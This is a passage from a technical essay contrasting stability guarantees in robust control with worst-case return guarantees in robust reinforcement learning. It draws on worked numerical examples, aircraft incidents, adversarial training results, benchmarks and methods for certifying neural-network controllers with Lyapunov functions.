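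A bound on expected return would have required someone to assign a probability to those stick movements, and the same judgement would have led them to assign a very small one. Simulator data could have reinforced the mistake. In landings with similar turbulence, one test pilot's stick activity averaged 24 in flight and 7 in the simulator, on the same scale.

Nobody had proved a stability certificate for the pilot and aircraft together, so the crash doesn't contradict one. It shows that a delay measured for small movements can be a very poor estimate of the delay during large ones. FlightGlobal reported that Saab's later software used filters to limit stick commands when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. According to AGARD, the revised control strategy also weakened the response to sudden commands, which tends to make the aircraft less agile.

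### A controller that raises its own gain

Adaptive controllers adjust their own parameters while they run. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), researchers had proved strong results about them by the 1970s for linear plants with unknown parameters, including convergence to optimal performance. *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists assumptions behind the proofs for one common family: a known delay, known upper limits on the plant's order and the known sign of one coefficient.

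*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) studies plants with fast dynamics that the model omits. It finds that the equations for the output and parameter errors contain two parts with infinite gain. Certain commands or persistent disturbances can therefore raise the controller's gain until the loop becomes unstable.

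In a simplified version, the designer believes the plant is y′ = −y + 2u + d, where d is a disturbance. The controller is u = −k·y, with k increasing at the rate y² whenever y is nonzero. In this model the increase is harmless, because the closed loop is stable for every positive k.

Now suppose the real actuator adds the fast dynamics 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which are the usual choice in discussions of this counterexample. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

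s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

and the loop is stable only while 229 + 458k is below 31 × 259, which means k below 17. A constant disturbance of 1 keeps y near 1/(1 + 2k), never quite zero, so k keeps rising. If we measure time in seconds, k goes from 0 to 17 in about two hours. Over those two hours y falls from 1 to 0.03, so the controller's performance steadily improves until a growing oscillation begins.

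One remedy is a projection algorithm, which keeps the adapted parameters within fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that this also keeps all signals bounded for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the one in the original counterexample. In the simplified version of that counterexample, capping k at 10 would prevent the instability.

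*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) makes the dependence on model error explicit. It proves stability as long as the unmodelled part of the plant stays below a threshold proportional to the size of the signals. It also notes that, for controllers based on neural networks, a larger network may reduce the model error but can also lower the threshold.

### Goals, prices and probabilities

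These cases favour neither guarantee in general, because many things that matter about a robot have nothing to do with stability. For example, a delivery robot that never moves is stable but fails at its task. Gain bounds can rule out some poor performance, such as a strong response to pushes, but they are an awkward way to specify prompt delivery.

Suppose a delivery earns 100 and each step costs 1. A fast route takes 10 steps with a 1% risk of a crash, and a slow route takes 40 steps with a 0.1% risk. If a crash costs C and, for simplicity, crashed runs also pay for all their steps, the expected returns are

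fast: 89 − 0.01·C
slow: 59.9 − 0.001·C

The slow route is better if C is above about 3,230. The same steering controller could follow either route, so stability margins cannot help the designer choose between them. The designer can add other events with known probabilities, such as a sensor that fails on one run in a thousand, to the transition law in the same way.

As in the earlier crash example, the expected return also limits the probability of a crash. With C = 10,000, the best possible return is 90, and a run that crashes returns at least 10,100 less than that. The slow route's expected return of 49.9 is therefore enough alone to show that its crash probability is at most (90 − 49.9)/10,100, or about 0.4%, though the true probability is 0.1%. Neither route has a useful lower bound on every run's return, because either can end in a crash.

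A robust-control set doesn't assign probabilities to the plants in it. Including the plant with a seized motor may make a guarantee impossible for an unstable plant, even if the motor seizes only once in a billion hours. If the designer leaves it out, the proof doesn't cover a seizure.

However, the penalty assigned to a crash can be wrong. A designer who enters C = 1,000 when the penalty should be 10,000 will choose the fast route, with ten times the crash risk, even though the calculation is correct. A bound on every run's return has the same weakness because it uses the same reward. Stability margins don't depend on a penalty. Gain bounds depend on performance weights, which determine how much each signal counts, so a badly chosen weight can hide a large response, although the loop is still stable.

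### Keeping the state within limits

A third kind of guarantee, invariance, directly addresses requirements that are limits, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum lean. A set of states is invariant under a controller if a run that starts in the set never leaves it, for any plant and disturbance the designer has allowed.

Suppose the pushes on the robot with the limited motor have size at most 0.2. Full correction followed by the worst push changes a lean r above 0.5 to 2r − 0.8. This is no larger than r as long as r is at most 0.8, so the robot can stay between −0.8 and 0.8 forever. The rule u = −2x, cut off at ±1, keeps it there. If wear might reduce the motor to 90% of its strength, the range shrinks to ±0.7.

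Suppose the hardware can withstand a lean of 0.9. A lean of 0.85 is within the limit, but two bad pushes take it to 0.9 and then 1.0. Reachability analysis finds such states by working backwards from the limit. To stay within 0.9 for one step, the robot must start within 0.85. For two steps it must start within 0.825, and for three steps within 0.8125. These numbers approach 0.8, the edge of the invariant set.

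This guarantee covers every allowed push and all future time, but it doesn't require the lean to settle. A robot that swings between −0.8 and 0.8 forever satisfies it. The guarantee also requires bounded pushes. With Gaussian pushes, no bounded range of leans is invariant, and the designer can only limit the probability of leaving a given range within a stated number of steps.

Designers often enforce such limits with a filter between the controller or pilot and the motors. The filter changes a command only when it would risk violating a limit. One method uses a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter keeps the function's value from falling too quickly.

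*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of this method on an F-16. Near a limit, the system gave less weight to the pilot's commands and more to those of a backup controller. When the pilot tried to fly past the altitude limits, the system resisted, but the aircraft bounced mildly up and down as control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup controller. The team could have reduced the bouncing by taking more authority away from the pilot, but chose not to.

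Similar filters can address saturation. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) filter the reference commands, and the loop behaves as its linear design predicts as long as these commands are small enough. In *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024), a simulated aircraft goes out of control during an extreme manoeuvre once it leaves the region where its controls are effective. A limiter on the commands prevents this.

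### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning has a popular constraint that looks similar. In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy maximises its return while keeping a second quantity, often called the safety cost, below a limit. Zhang and colleagues note that this limit usually applies to the expected long-term cost, which adds up over time as the return does. They add that most of the algorithms they list can't ensure that the limit holds during learning.

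Suppose each step with a lean beyond 0.9 adds a safety cost of 1, and the expected total per run may be at most 0.1. A policy can satisfy this constraint by spending 100 steps beyond the limit on one run in 1,000, or by crossing the limit for a single step on one run in ten. If a single crossing destroys the robot, the constraint allows the policy to destroy it on 10% of runs.

Discounting the safety cost weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a policy that exceeds the limit from step 688 onward in every run has a discounted safety cost of 0.099, which is allowed.

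The constraint acts as a hard limit on the state only when the permitted expected cost is zero. Because the cost can't be negative, a zero average means that crossings have probability zero at every step. This case is difficult for algorithms that use sampled runs, because observing no crossings doesn't prove that their probability is zero.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

In robust control, engineers usually build the set from component tolerances, measured responses and a judgement about where the model stops being reliable. This judgement can matter a great deal. For an unstable aircraft, Stein estimates the smallest achievable peak of a quantity called the sensitivity as

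exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

Here p is the unstable pole, the loop must perform well up to frequency Ω₁, and engineers can rely on the model up to frequency Ωₐ. The reciprocal of this peak is the loop's closest distance to the point of instability. For the LQR robot, that distance was at least 1.

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second. These values give a peak of 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees. One reason for choosing 40 was that the fuselage was thought to start bending at that frequency. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) found that the first bending modes began at about 70. Setting Ωₐ to 70 in the same formula gives a peak of 1.37 and a phase margin of 43 degrees. But Grauer's model of the aircraft at Mach 0.9 has a phase margin of 35 degrees, so bending was probably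 not the only limit on the margin.

Engineers can also lower the requirement. The usual margins are meant to cover a military aircraft's whole life. When the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, had difficulty meeting them in parts of its flight range, engineers worked out lower requirements for its particular mission. The X-29's requirements were also relaxed, and it completed 374 flights without incident, according to Stein. Lowering the requirement seems sensible for a closely monitored research aircraft, but reducing the set of plant variations that a guarantee must cover always makes it easier to prove, even if engineers have learned nothing more about the plant.

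In robust reinforcement learning, the uncertainty set often comes from data, which contain little information about events that haven't happened. After 1,000 steps without a crash, a crash probability of 0.3% per step is still plausible, because a robot with that probability survives 1,000 steps about 5% of the time. If the set includes that probability, a robot that earns 1 per step until it crashes has a guaranteed return of 77 out of a possible 100 with γ = 0.99. Raising the guarantee to 95 takes about 5,600 steps without a crash, all under the same conditions the robot will work in.

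A plant can come to differ from the ones that engineers tested. The Gripen that crashed in 1993 was the first production model. It was lighter than the test aircraft, its stick needed less force, and the stick could command a faster roll. SHK couldn't measure the effect of each difference but concluded that together they contributed to the crash. It also found that nobody had set clear limits on how far an aircraft could differ from the tested configuration before it needed further validation.

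An operator can also take a plant outside the set. Stein gives the example of the Chernobyl reactor, in what he calls his own simplified reading of the accident. The reactor was stable at its normal power of 3,200 megawatts but unstable at low power, and only a written rule against sustained operation below 700 megawatts kept it in the stable range. On the night of the accident, operators ran it at about 200. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available control rods at full speed, but they were too few and too slow.

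The consequences of a slightly wrong set depend on the guarantee. If the motor of the robot with a = 2 and k = 1.5 loses 34% of its strength, just over the tolerated third, the loop becomes unstable, but the lean grows by only 1% per step and takes about 70 steps to double. The gain bound rises steeply as the loss approaches a third, which gives a warning that the stability proof does not.

When rewards are bounded and discounted, a small enough error in the transition probabilities might lower a guaranteed return only from 95 to 94. This makes the return bound more dependable than a yes-or-no verdict on stability, but the plant may have gone from recovering slowly to falling slowly with hardly any change in its return.

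Enlarging the set of transition probabilities doesn't always repair the guarantee. If the model's state omits the position of a rate-limited control surface, the same state and command can lead to quite different next states. The designer could enlarge the set to cover all of them, but the guaranteed return might then be too low to be useful. Adding the surface's position to the state solves the problem without enlarging the set.

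## Why are the two guarantees so often taken for the same thing?

The two guarantees are often confused because both fields use the same words and much the same formula, and because the usual examples and tests rarely distinguish between them. Most papers on either guarantee do define their terms, and specialists can tell a stable loop from a high return. The papers show where the two meanings are confused, but not how many readers are misled.

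### "Robust" and "stable"

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) warn in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* that robustness "can have very different meanings". They define a robust controller, in the strict control-theory sense, as one that "stabilizes every member from a set of uncertain processes".

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning algorithms, starts from the robust MDP, where the aim is "a policy with high worst-case return". The return in its formula is an expected value, so this worst-case return is the robust value of the earlier sections.

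Experiments often use "robustness" in a weaker sense. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a trained policy at many masses and frictions and uses "the average return across all parameter configurations" as its robustness metric. A policy can score well on this metric and still fail completely at some of those settings.

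"Stable" has at least as many meanings. For a plant without noise, Turchetta and colleagues use it to mean that the state tends to the operating point. If noise persists, they require only that the state do so on average or stay within some bound. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "training stability" for a property of the learning process, and measures it by "the percentage decrease in the protagonist's performance" from one evaluation to the next, where the protagonist is the policy in training. Training can be perfectly stable in this sense and still produce a policy that lets the robot fall.

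Mathematicians also call an optimisation problem stable if small changes in its data change its optimal value only slightly. Ramani proves a property of this kind without calling it stability: the robust optimal cost and the true cost of the resulting policy both "converge to the true optimal value function" as samples accumulate. The control loop can still be unstable when the optimal cost is stable in this sense. In the discounted example with a = 2, r = 10 and γ = 0.3, raising a by 0.1% raises the optimal cost by only 0.6%, but the state grows by 51% per step both before and after the change.

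### How the game moved from control to learning

Both fields write their problem as a minimisation against an opponent who maximises, partly because reinforcement learning took this form from control theory. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper expanded into a journal article in 2005, brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning.

Model error can be treated as a disturbance that an unknown system generates from the plant's own output. Such a disturbance is strongly correlated over time, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. By the small-gain theorem, the closed loop is guaranteed to be stable if the controller keeps the gain from disturbance to output below some limit g.

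To find such a controller, they train a second agent, the "disturber", which chooses the disturbance w. The learner's reward includes a bonus of g²·w² for withstanding it. This bonus is the H-infinity game's penalty on disturbances, so w can be arbitrarily large, but the disturber gains only if the damage outweighs the penalty.

Near the upright position of a pendulum, where the equations are nearly linear, Morimoto and Doya's learned controller converged to the solution of the H-infinity equations. They then trained a controller to swing the pendulum up from below, using a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. This controller also succeeded with 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3. A standard learned controller failed with the heavier weight and higher friction, although it had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum.

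In this work's linear test, learning began from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum. The value function was also discounted, so the guarantee, as in discounted LQR, applies to a plant that is easier to stabilise than the real one. The link between the game and stability was therefore already weaker in the first paper to use the game in reinforcement learning.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and simulated robots that run, hop and swim. It treats errors in the model as extra forces on the robot. An adversary receives the same state as the policy and applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Training alternates between the two, with one held fixed while the other improves.

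Pinto and colleagues describe this as an H-infinity problem, but their objective does not penalize the adversary for the force it applies. They limit the size of that force instead, and the return is a discounted sum over a run of finite length. The min–max expression looks almost unchanged, so the substitution is easy to miss.

Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on a running task and 5,854 on a walking task, against 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. It scored slightly lower than ordinary training on the swimming and hopping tasks. When the mass or friction changed after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward.

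### When a push can stand in for a model error

With a = 2 and k = 1.5, the robot's lean halves at every step. If the true a is 2.6, the lean instead grows by 10% per step. The error in a acts as an extra push of 0.6·x. An opponent who can see the lean can apply exactly the same push, provided it may push harder as the robot leans further.

If this opponent can push with any force up to d·|x|, the worst it can do is raise the factor from 0.5 to 0.5 + d, so the robot stays up as long as d is below 0.5. The robot tolerates errors in a up to the same limit. So when the opponent's maximum force is proportional to the lean, the limit on d is the stability margin.

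Suppose the opponent's force is limited to 0.2, however far the robot leans. The opponent can then imitate the error only up to a lean of 1/3, where 0.6·x reaches 0.2. Its force is too small beyond that, and the lean never exceeds 0.4. If the robot earns 1 for every step with a lean below 1, it gets the maximum return against this opponent, yet it falls when a is 2.6. A learning algorithm also cannot increase this return by moving from k = 1.5 to k = 2, although that would double the tolerated error in a.

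The capped test does give useful information, since a lean of 0.4 from a push of 0.2 means a gain of 2. A linear loop has the same gain for pushes of every size, so the small-gain theorem gives the correct tolerance of 1/2. The score omits this ratio. For linear plants with quadratic cost, Lee and colleagues show that one can solve a problem with a hard limit on the opponent through a sequence of games that replace the limit with a penalty. With a nonlinear loop, such as the robot with a limited motor, a test at one force gives little information about larger ones.

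To reproduce the effect of a modelling error, a push must also act where the error does. In the hopping task, Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes on the foot, while the mass test changes the torso's mass. Extra torso mass acts like a force proportional to the torso's acceleration, which a push on the foot cannot generally reproduce. The H-infinity argument therefore doesn't explain the better scores at other masses, which are an experimental finding about these robots.

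### The adversarial scheme on a linear plant

If the price is restored and the discount removed, does alternating training deliver the H-infinity guarantee? Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested this on linear plants with quadratic cost, where they could use exact gradients. They found that alternating greedy updates can easily destabilise the loop. One of their examples has a single state:

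x(t+1) = 2.7·x(t) − 0.45·u(t) − 0.15·w(t)

The cost per step is x² + u² − 2.07·w², so the penalty factor g, the square root of 2.07, is about 1.44. If the controller is u = k·x and the opponent is w = −L·x, each step multiplies the state by 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15L. Without an opponent, any k between about 3.78 and 8.22 stabilises the plant.

Zhang and colleagues start at k = 4.6, where the factor is 0.63, well below 1, and hold k fixed while the opponent improves. The opponent's payoff rises without limit as L approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1. Even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, the updates move directly toward instability.

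The missing condition is called robust stability. It requires the starting controller to stabilise the plant and also keep the gain from w to x and u below g. At k = 4.6 the gain is 1.91, which is too high. Only values of k between about 4.95 and 6.66 satisfy the condition, so much of the stabilising range is unsuitable as a starting point.

Even from a good starting point, the loop can become unstable. At k = 6.6 the gain is 1.37, and the loop is still stable when the opponent settles at its best reply, L = −2.56. But when Zhang and colleagues then hold L fixed and keep improving k, the loop eventually becomes unstable again, however small the steps.

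The learner's net cost is lowest at the very edge of instability because the penalty on the frozen opponent's push is subtracted from it. That penalty is 2.07·(2.56)²·x², or about 13.6·x², at every step. At k = 3, the learner's own cost is only 10·x², so its net cost is about −3.6·x² per step, and a larger state lowers it further. Once k is below 3.78, the robot stays up only because the frozen opponent's push happens to support it.

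Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm with two loops. After each step of the controller, the opponent takes enough steps to reach its best reply, so the controller can't exploit an outdated opponent. They prove that if the first controller satisfies the robust stability condition and the controller's steps are small enough, every later controller satisfies it too, and the sequence converges to the best controller. In the example, the largest steps the proof allows take k from 6.6 to 5.78, 5.52 and then 5.50, the optimum to two decimals.

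| Starting point | Gain (must be below 1.44) | Updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4.6 | 1.91 | Opponent improves while k is fixed | Unstable |
| k = 6.6 | 1.37 | Each side improves for a long time in turn | Unstable |
| k = 6.6 | 1.37 | One controller step, then the opponent's best reply | Converges |
| k = 4.6, adjusted first | Reduced below 1.44 | One step each in turn | Converges |

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues correct the bad start by first changing k to lower the gain itself, estimating the slope from small changes in k. Alternating single steps then converged quickly. Single steps, and even simultaneous updates, also worked in many other simulations with a suitable start. But some schedules with several opponent steps per round failed even with a suitable start, so giving the opponent more steps isn't always safer unless it gets enough to converge.

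These examples show that posing the right game isn't enough for the guarantee, because the starting controller and the order of the updates can determine whether the loop stays stable. The examples are small and linear, and they don't show that Pinto and colleagues' robots became unstable in the same way. With a capped force and runs of finite length, the payoff can't become infinite as it does here.

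### How later papers read that result

One response, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022), keeps the control-theory meaning of stability and adds a limit on the loop's gain to the training of both agents. A neural network learns an approximate Lyapunov function, and each agent incurs a penalty when this function rises by more than the gain limit permits. Zhai and colleagues report that, over 100 combinations of masses, their policies succeeded in 38% of runs on the hopping task, compared with 20% for the original adversarial scheme and 15% for ordinary training.

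The theorem concerns an average over states, and the training method imposes its condition through a penalty and a learned function. Training therefore pushes the policy towards a low gain but does not prove that the finished policy has one.

The 2025 and 2026 papers by Wu and colleagues mainly address the difficulty of learning. *UACER* cites the linear-quadratic result as proof that problems of "training stability and convergence" are inherent in the adversarial scheme. To reduce these problems, Wu and colleagues train several networks to estimate the value of each action and combine the estimates, with a bonus for disagreement that fades during training. They also cap the adversary's force to keep the policy from collapsing.

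On a sparse-reward task in which a cart must swing up a pole, the average drop in return between evaluations was 17%, compared with 36% for the next best method. This is useful progress in learning, but in the linear example the physical loop became unstable, and a smoother learning curve doesn't show that this problem has gone. A result about the stability of the physical loop has become the motivation for making learning more stable.

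Wu and colleagues observe that a strong adversary keeps driving the robot into states it can't recover from, where the robot learns little. Their 2026 method, RACER, therefore rewards the adversary less when the robot is already at risk, for example when its torso is low. On a running task, the resulting policy scored 300 against an adversary trained specially to defeat it, while the original scheme's policy scored 258 in the same kind of test.

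Having the adversary ease off in risky states makes sense as a way of teaching the controller. It also makes the adversary less like a model error, which pushes the balancing robot hardest when the robot leans furthest. Returns may well improve, but the argument that treats the adversary as a stand-in for model error becomes weaker.

### Examples in which the score and stability agree

Many people first learn optimal control through LQR, where low cost and stability go together unusually well. Turchetta and colleagues write that performance and robustness "go hand in hand for the LQR", then contrast this with LQG. A student who has seen only LQR could easily take the agreement for a general rule.

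Simulated balancing tasks also make the two guarantees easy to confuse. In the standard inverted-pendulum task, a policy earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is within 0.2 radians of upright, for up to 1,000 steps. It earns nothing more once the pole falls, so the score seems to measure stability. Pinto and colleagues report a score of exactly 1,000, with no spread, for both adversarial and ordinary training.

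A perfect score doesn't show how large the stability margin is, or even that the loop is stable. If the pole starts 0.01 radians from upright and its tilt grows by 0.25% per step, it is only 0.12 radians from upright after 1,000 steps, so the policy still gets the perfect score of 1,000.

### What robustness benchmarks measure

Benchmarks make it routine to report returns as a measure of robustness. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks in which testers can disturb a policy's observations, its actions or the environment itself. Its stated objective is the expected total reward under the disturbed model. An opponent may choose the disturbance in some tests, but in others it is random, and the objective then does not include even the worst case over models.

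Individual papers include smaller versions of such tests. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the mass of a robot's body after training and remeasures the policy's performance. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, changes gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and the hands' starting pose. Gravity and friction can change between runs or at every step. For a stability guarantee, these two cases are different uncertainty sets, because a loop that is stable for every fixed value may be unstable when the value changes during a run.

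A policy that falls in one test can still have a higher average score than one that never falls. Suppose a walking robot can earn up to 1,000 points, and we test it at ten masses. One policy earns 1,000 points at nine masses but falls early at the tenth and earns 50, for an average of 905. Another walks more slowly but stays up at all ten masses and earns 880 each time.

| | Average score | Lowest score |
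|---|---|---|
| Fast policy, falls at one mass | 905 | 50 |
| Slow policy, never falls | 880 | 880 |

A paper that reports only the average would call the fast policy more robust. Reporting the lowest score as well would reveal the failure without extra tests, as would a success rate like the one Zhai and colleagues use. None of these figures is a guarantee for masses between the ten tested, or for errors that the test omits.

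There are still good reasons to use returns. A piano-playing hand has no single operating point that it should go back to, so its designers would first have to decide what a stability margin means for it. Returns also let researchers compare very different algorithms on the same tasks.

In the largest of these comparisons, Chen and colleagues tested robust algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of perturbation, including delays in the control loop. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both did much worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of change a method was designed to withstand did not reliably predict where it would do well. The word "robust" in an algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to its returns, and an even less reliable guide to the stability of its loop.

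### The case that the overlap is useful

Some researchers see the resemblance between the fields as an opportunity. Zhang and colleagues describe their linear-quadratic game as a robust MDP carried over to continuous control, and they obtain robust stability from a reinforcement-learning algorithm. On this view, the mistake is to ignore the conditions under which the two problems coincide, and treating the problems as entirely separate would waste useful methods.

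The strongest support comes from μ-synthesis, the design of a controller that minimizes the upper bound on μ. The standard method, DK-iteration, alternates between two steps. In the K step, engineers fix the units of the signals and design an H-infinity controller. In the D step, they keep the controller and look for units that give a smaller bound.

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) carries out both steps without a model of the plant. The K step uses the double-loop adversarial algorithm, and the D step changes the units slightly to estimate how they affect the result. The method requires measurements of the full state. It is also restricted to using the same units at every frequency, but the resulting bound also covers errors that vary while the loop runs.

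*Model-Free μ-Synthesis* (2024) extends the approach to controllers that measure only part of the state. The method searches directly for a controller with a small bound and sometimes outperforms DK-iteration. Under assumptions that include a form of coercivity, the search is guaranteed to converge to a point where it can find no direction of improvement.

In this work, adversarial learning serves a robust-control objective because the quantity the algorithm reduces is a bound on how much model error the loop tolerates. The shared formula is therefore more than a coincidence of notation. It gives no similar support to a neural-network policy trained against a capped force and judged by its average return, even though both methods involve training against an adversary.

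## Can a learned controller be given both guarantees?

For a small enough system, a learned controller can have both guarantees. Take the robot with a = 2 and b = 1, and suppose that training has produced a very small neural network:

u = −1.2·x − 0.6·tanh(x)

The function tanh, a common building block of neural networks, is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at ±1 for large ones. For any x, tanh(x) equals s·x for some s between 0 and 1, so this controller acts like a linear one whose gain varies between 1.2 and 1.8. Each step multiplies the lean by a factor between 0.2 and 0.8. If the motor's strength can also be off by up to 10%, that range widens to between 0.02 and 0.92.

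The loop is therefore stable for every such motor, and the sum of squared leans is at most 1/(1 − 0.92²) = 6.5 times x(0)². If the reward is −x² per step, the return is at least −6.5·x(0)² for every motor in the set, with or without discounting.

Researchers can get similar results for larger networks and plants in several ways. With most of these methods, they prove stability or a margin but only measure the return.

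### Bounding the network's nonlinearities

Each neuron in a large network has its own s, and nobody can check every combination by hand. Engineers instead describe each neuron by an inequality called a quadratic constraint. For example, if w = tanh(v), then w·(v − w) is never negative, because w has the same sign as v and is no larger in magnitude.

For the small network above, v = x and the next lean is 0.8·x − 0.6·w. Adding 0.96 times the constraint to the change in x² gives

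(0.8·x − 0.6·w)² − x² + 0.96·w·(x − w) = −0.36·x² − 0.6·w²

The right-hand side is negative whenever the robot leans, and the added term is never negative, so x² must fall at every step, which makes it a Lyapunov function. For a larger network, a computer searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function and one multiplier per neuron (0.96 in this example) by solving a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Allowing for uncertainty in the motor adds one more constraint, so the same calculation can certify a stability margin.

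*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) uses this method to train a controller with 16 tanh neurons for a flexible rod on a cart. After each learning step, the program checks whether it can still certify the required disk margin. If it can't, it replaces the controller with a nearby one that passes.

| Controller | Approximate return (maximum 4,000) | Certified margin |
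|---|---|---|
| Neural networks without the requirement | 3,000 | None |
| Neural network with the requirement | 2,250 | 3 dB and 20° |
| Linear controller with the requirement | 1,500 | 3 dB and 20° |

Requiring the margin reduced the neural network's return by a quarter, but the network still did much better than a linear controller with the same certificate. The returns are averages over three training runs, so they are not lower bounds for a set of plants.

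The returns and the margin also belong to different plants. Junnarkar and colleagues trained on a four-state model in which the rod bends, but certified the margin on a two-state model in which it is rigid. A margin is meant to cover such differences, but the difference between these two models is too large. In the flexible model, a rapidly alternating force moves the rod's tip in the opposite direction from the rigid model's prediction. The certified disk doesn't include this reversal because its gains are all positive, from 0.70 to 1.43. The proof therefore doesn't cover the plant that produced the returns. It also leaves out the simulated motor's limit of 20 newtons.

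Quadratic constraints can reject a good controller too. In u = −1.5·x + tanh(x) − tanh(x), the two neurons cancel and the lean halves at every step. A test that treats each neuron separately must allow s = 1 for the first and s = 0 for the second. The gain would then be 0.5 and the lean would grow by half at every step, so the controller fails the test. Large networks can contain many neurons that partly cancel, which makes a failed test hard to interpret.

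### Verifying a Lyapunov function over a region

A network with bounded output can't stabilise an unstable plant from every state, for the same reason that a motor with limited force can't. We can prove at most that the loop recovers from states within a certain region, called its region of attraction.

With u = −2·tanh(x), for example, x² decreases at every step as long as the lean is below 1.91. At 90% motor strength, the limit drops to about 1.68. A robot that starts at 1.8 therefore recovers in the nominal model but falls if its motor is 10% too weak, so any verified region must be stated together with the plants it covers.

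For larger systems, researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function V. A solver then searches the region for any state where V does not decrease. If it finds one, they can add that state to the training data and retrain. If it proves that none exists, every trajectory that starts inside a level set of V within the region returns to the operating point.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10¹⁶ for eight. Solvers don't have to check every point, but their work grows in a similar way.

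The systems verified in recent work are therefore small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height in a magnetic field, a system with three states. The Lyapunov function decreases over a larger set than the guarantee covers, so the certified region is conservative. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that automatically make the Lyapunov function V positive, so the solver has fewer conditions to check. Its method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining, but the paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

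*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests systems with up to eight states, arranged in a ring where each state influences its neighbour. An LQR controller's invariant region fills 60% of the tested box when the system has two states but only 0.55% when it has eight. The learned controllers have larger invariant regions at every system size.

Much of this decline comes from geometry. The usual Lyapunov function for LQR is quadratic, so the region it certifies is an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid inside the box can fill at most 79% of it with two states and 1.6% with eight. The ring is also easier to control than most robots with eight states, because every state has its own control input. The paper calls verification in high dimensions an open challenge for the whole field.

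Another option is to give up the proof and estimate the region statistically. *SCORE* (2026) does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. In a simpler statistical test, if 10,000 starts chosen at random from the region all recover, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of the starts in the region fail. A particular gust of wind may still produce exactly those starts.

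*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also works with probabilities, but they come from random disturbances in the model. For example, a solver can prove that runs starting in a region converge with at least 99% probability under that model. This differs from having 99% confidence in an estimate based on tests.

### Building stability in before learning starts

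With the methods above, a designer trains a controller and then checks or corrects it. A robot that learns while it operates also needs protection during learning. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, points out that a program learning to control a helicopter by trial and error might crash thousands of helicopters before finding a stable controller.

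His solution is to add a learning network to a robust controller. He treats each tanh as an uncertain gain and the changes in the network's weights as further uncertainty. A μ test, or one based on integral quadratic constraints, then gives a range of weights within which the loop stays stable even while the weights are changing. The network learns within that range, and when its weights reach the edge, the program calculates a new range.

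The idea is easy to follow on the robot. Let

u = −1.5·x − θ·tanh(x)

where θ is the weight being learned. For any θ between −0.5 and 1.5, the effective gain stays between 1 and 3 and x² falls at every step. Because the same Lyapunov function works for the whole range, θ can change as often as the learning algorithm likes. That range is for the nominal motor. If the motor's strength may be off by 10%, the permitted range shrinks to about −0.38 to 1.22.

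Kretchmar applied the method to two simple positioning tasks, a distillation column, and a heating and air-conditioning system. Limiting the weights keeps the loop stable, but the best weights may lie outside the limits.

A designer can also build in stability by giving the network only the part of each measurement that the model can't predict. Suppose the robot already has the controller with k = 1.5, and a network adds an extra command v:

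x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + v(t) + w(t)

The controller can calculate the previous push as x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1) − v(t−1) and give the network only this number. If the model is exact, the network's commands don't affect its later inputs, so they don't create a new feedback loop. The robot then stays stable with any network whose output is at most L times its input, however large L is.

But if the true value of a is 2 + Δ, the calculated push includes Δ·x(t−1), which depends on the network's earlier commands. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability only if |Δ| is below 1/(2(1 + L)), which is 0.25 for L = 1 and 0.05 for L = 9. A controller that is "stable by construction" may therefore tolerate very little model error unless the designer also limits the network's gain.

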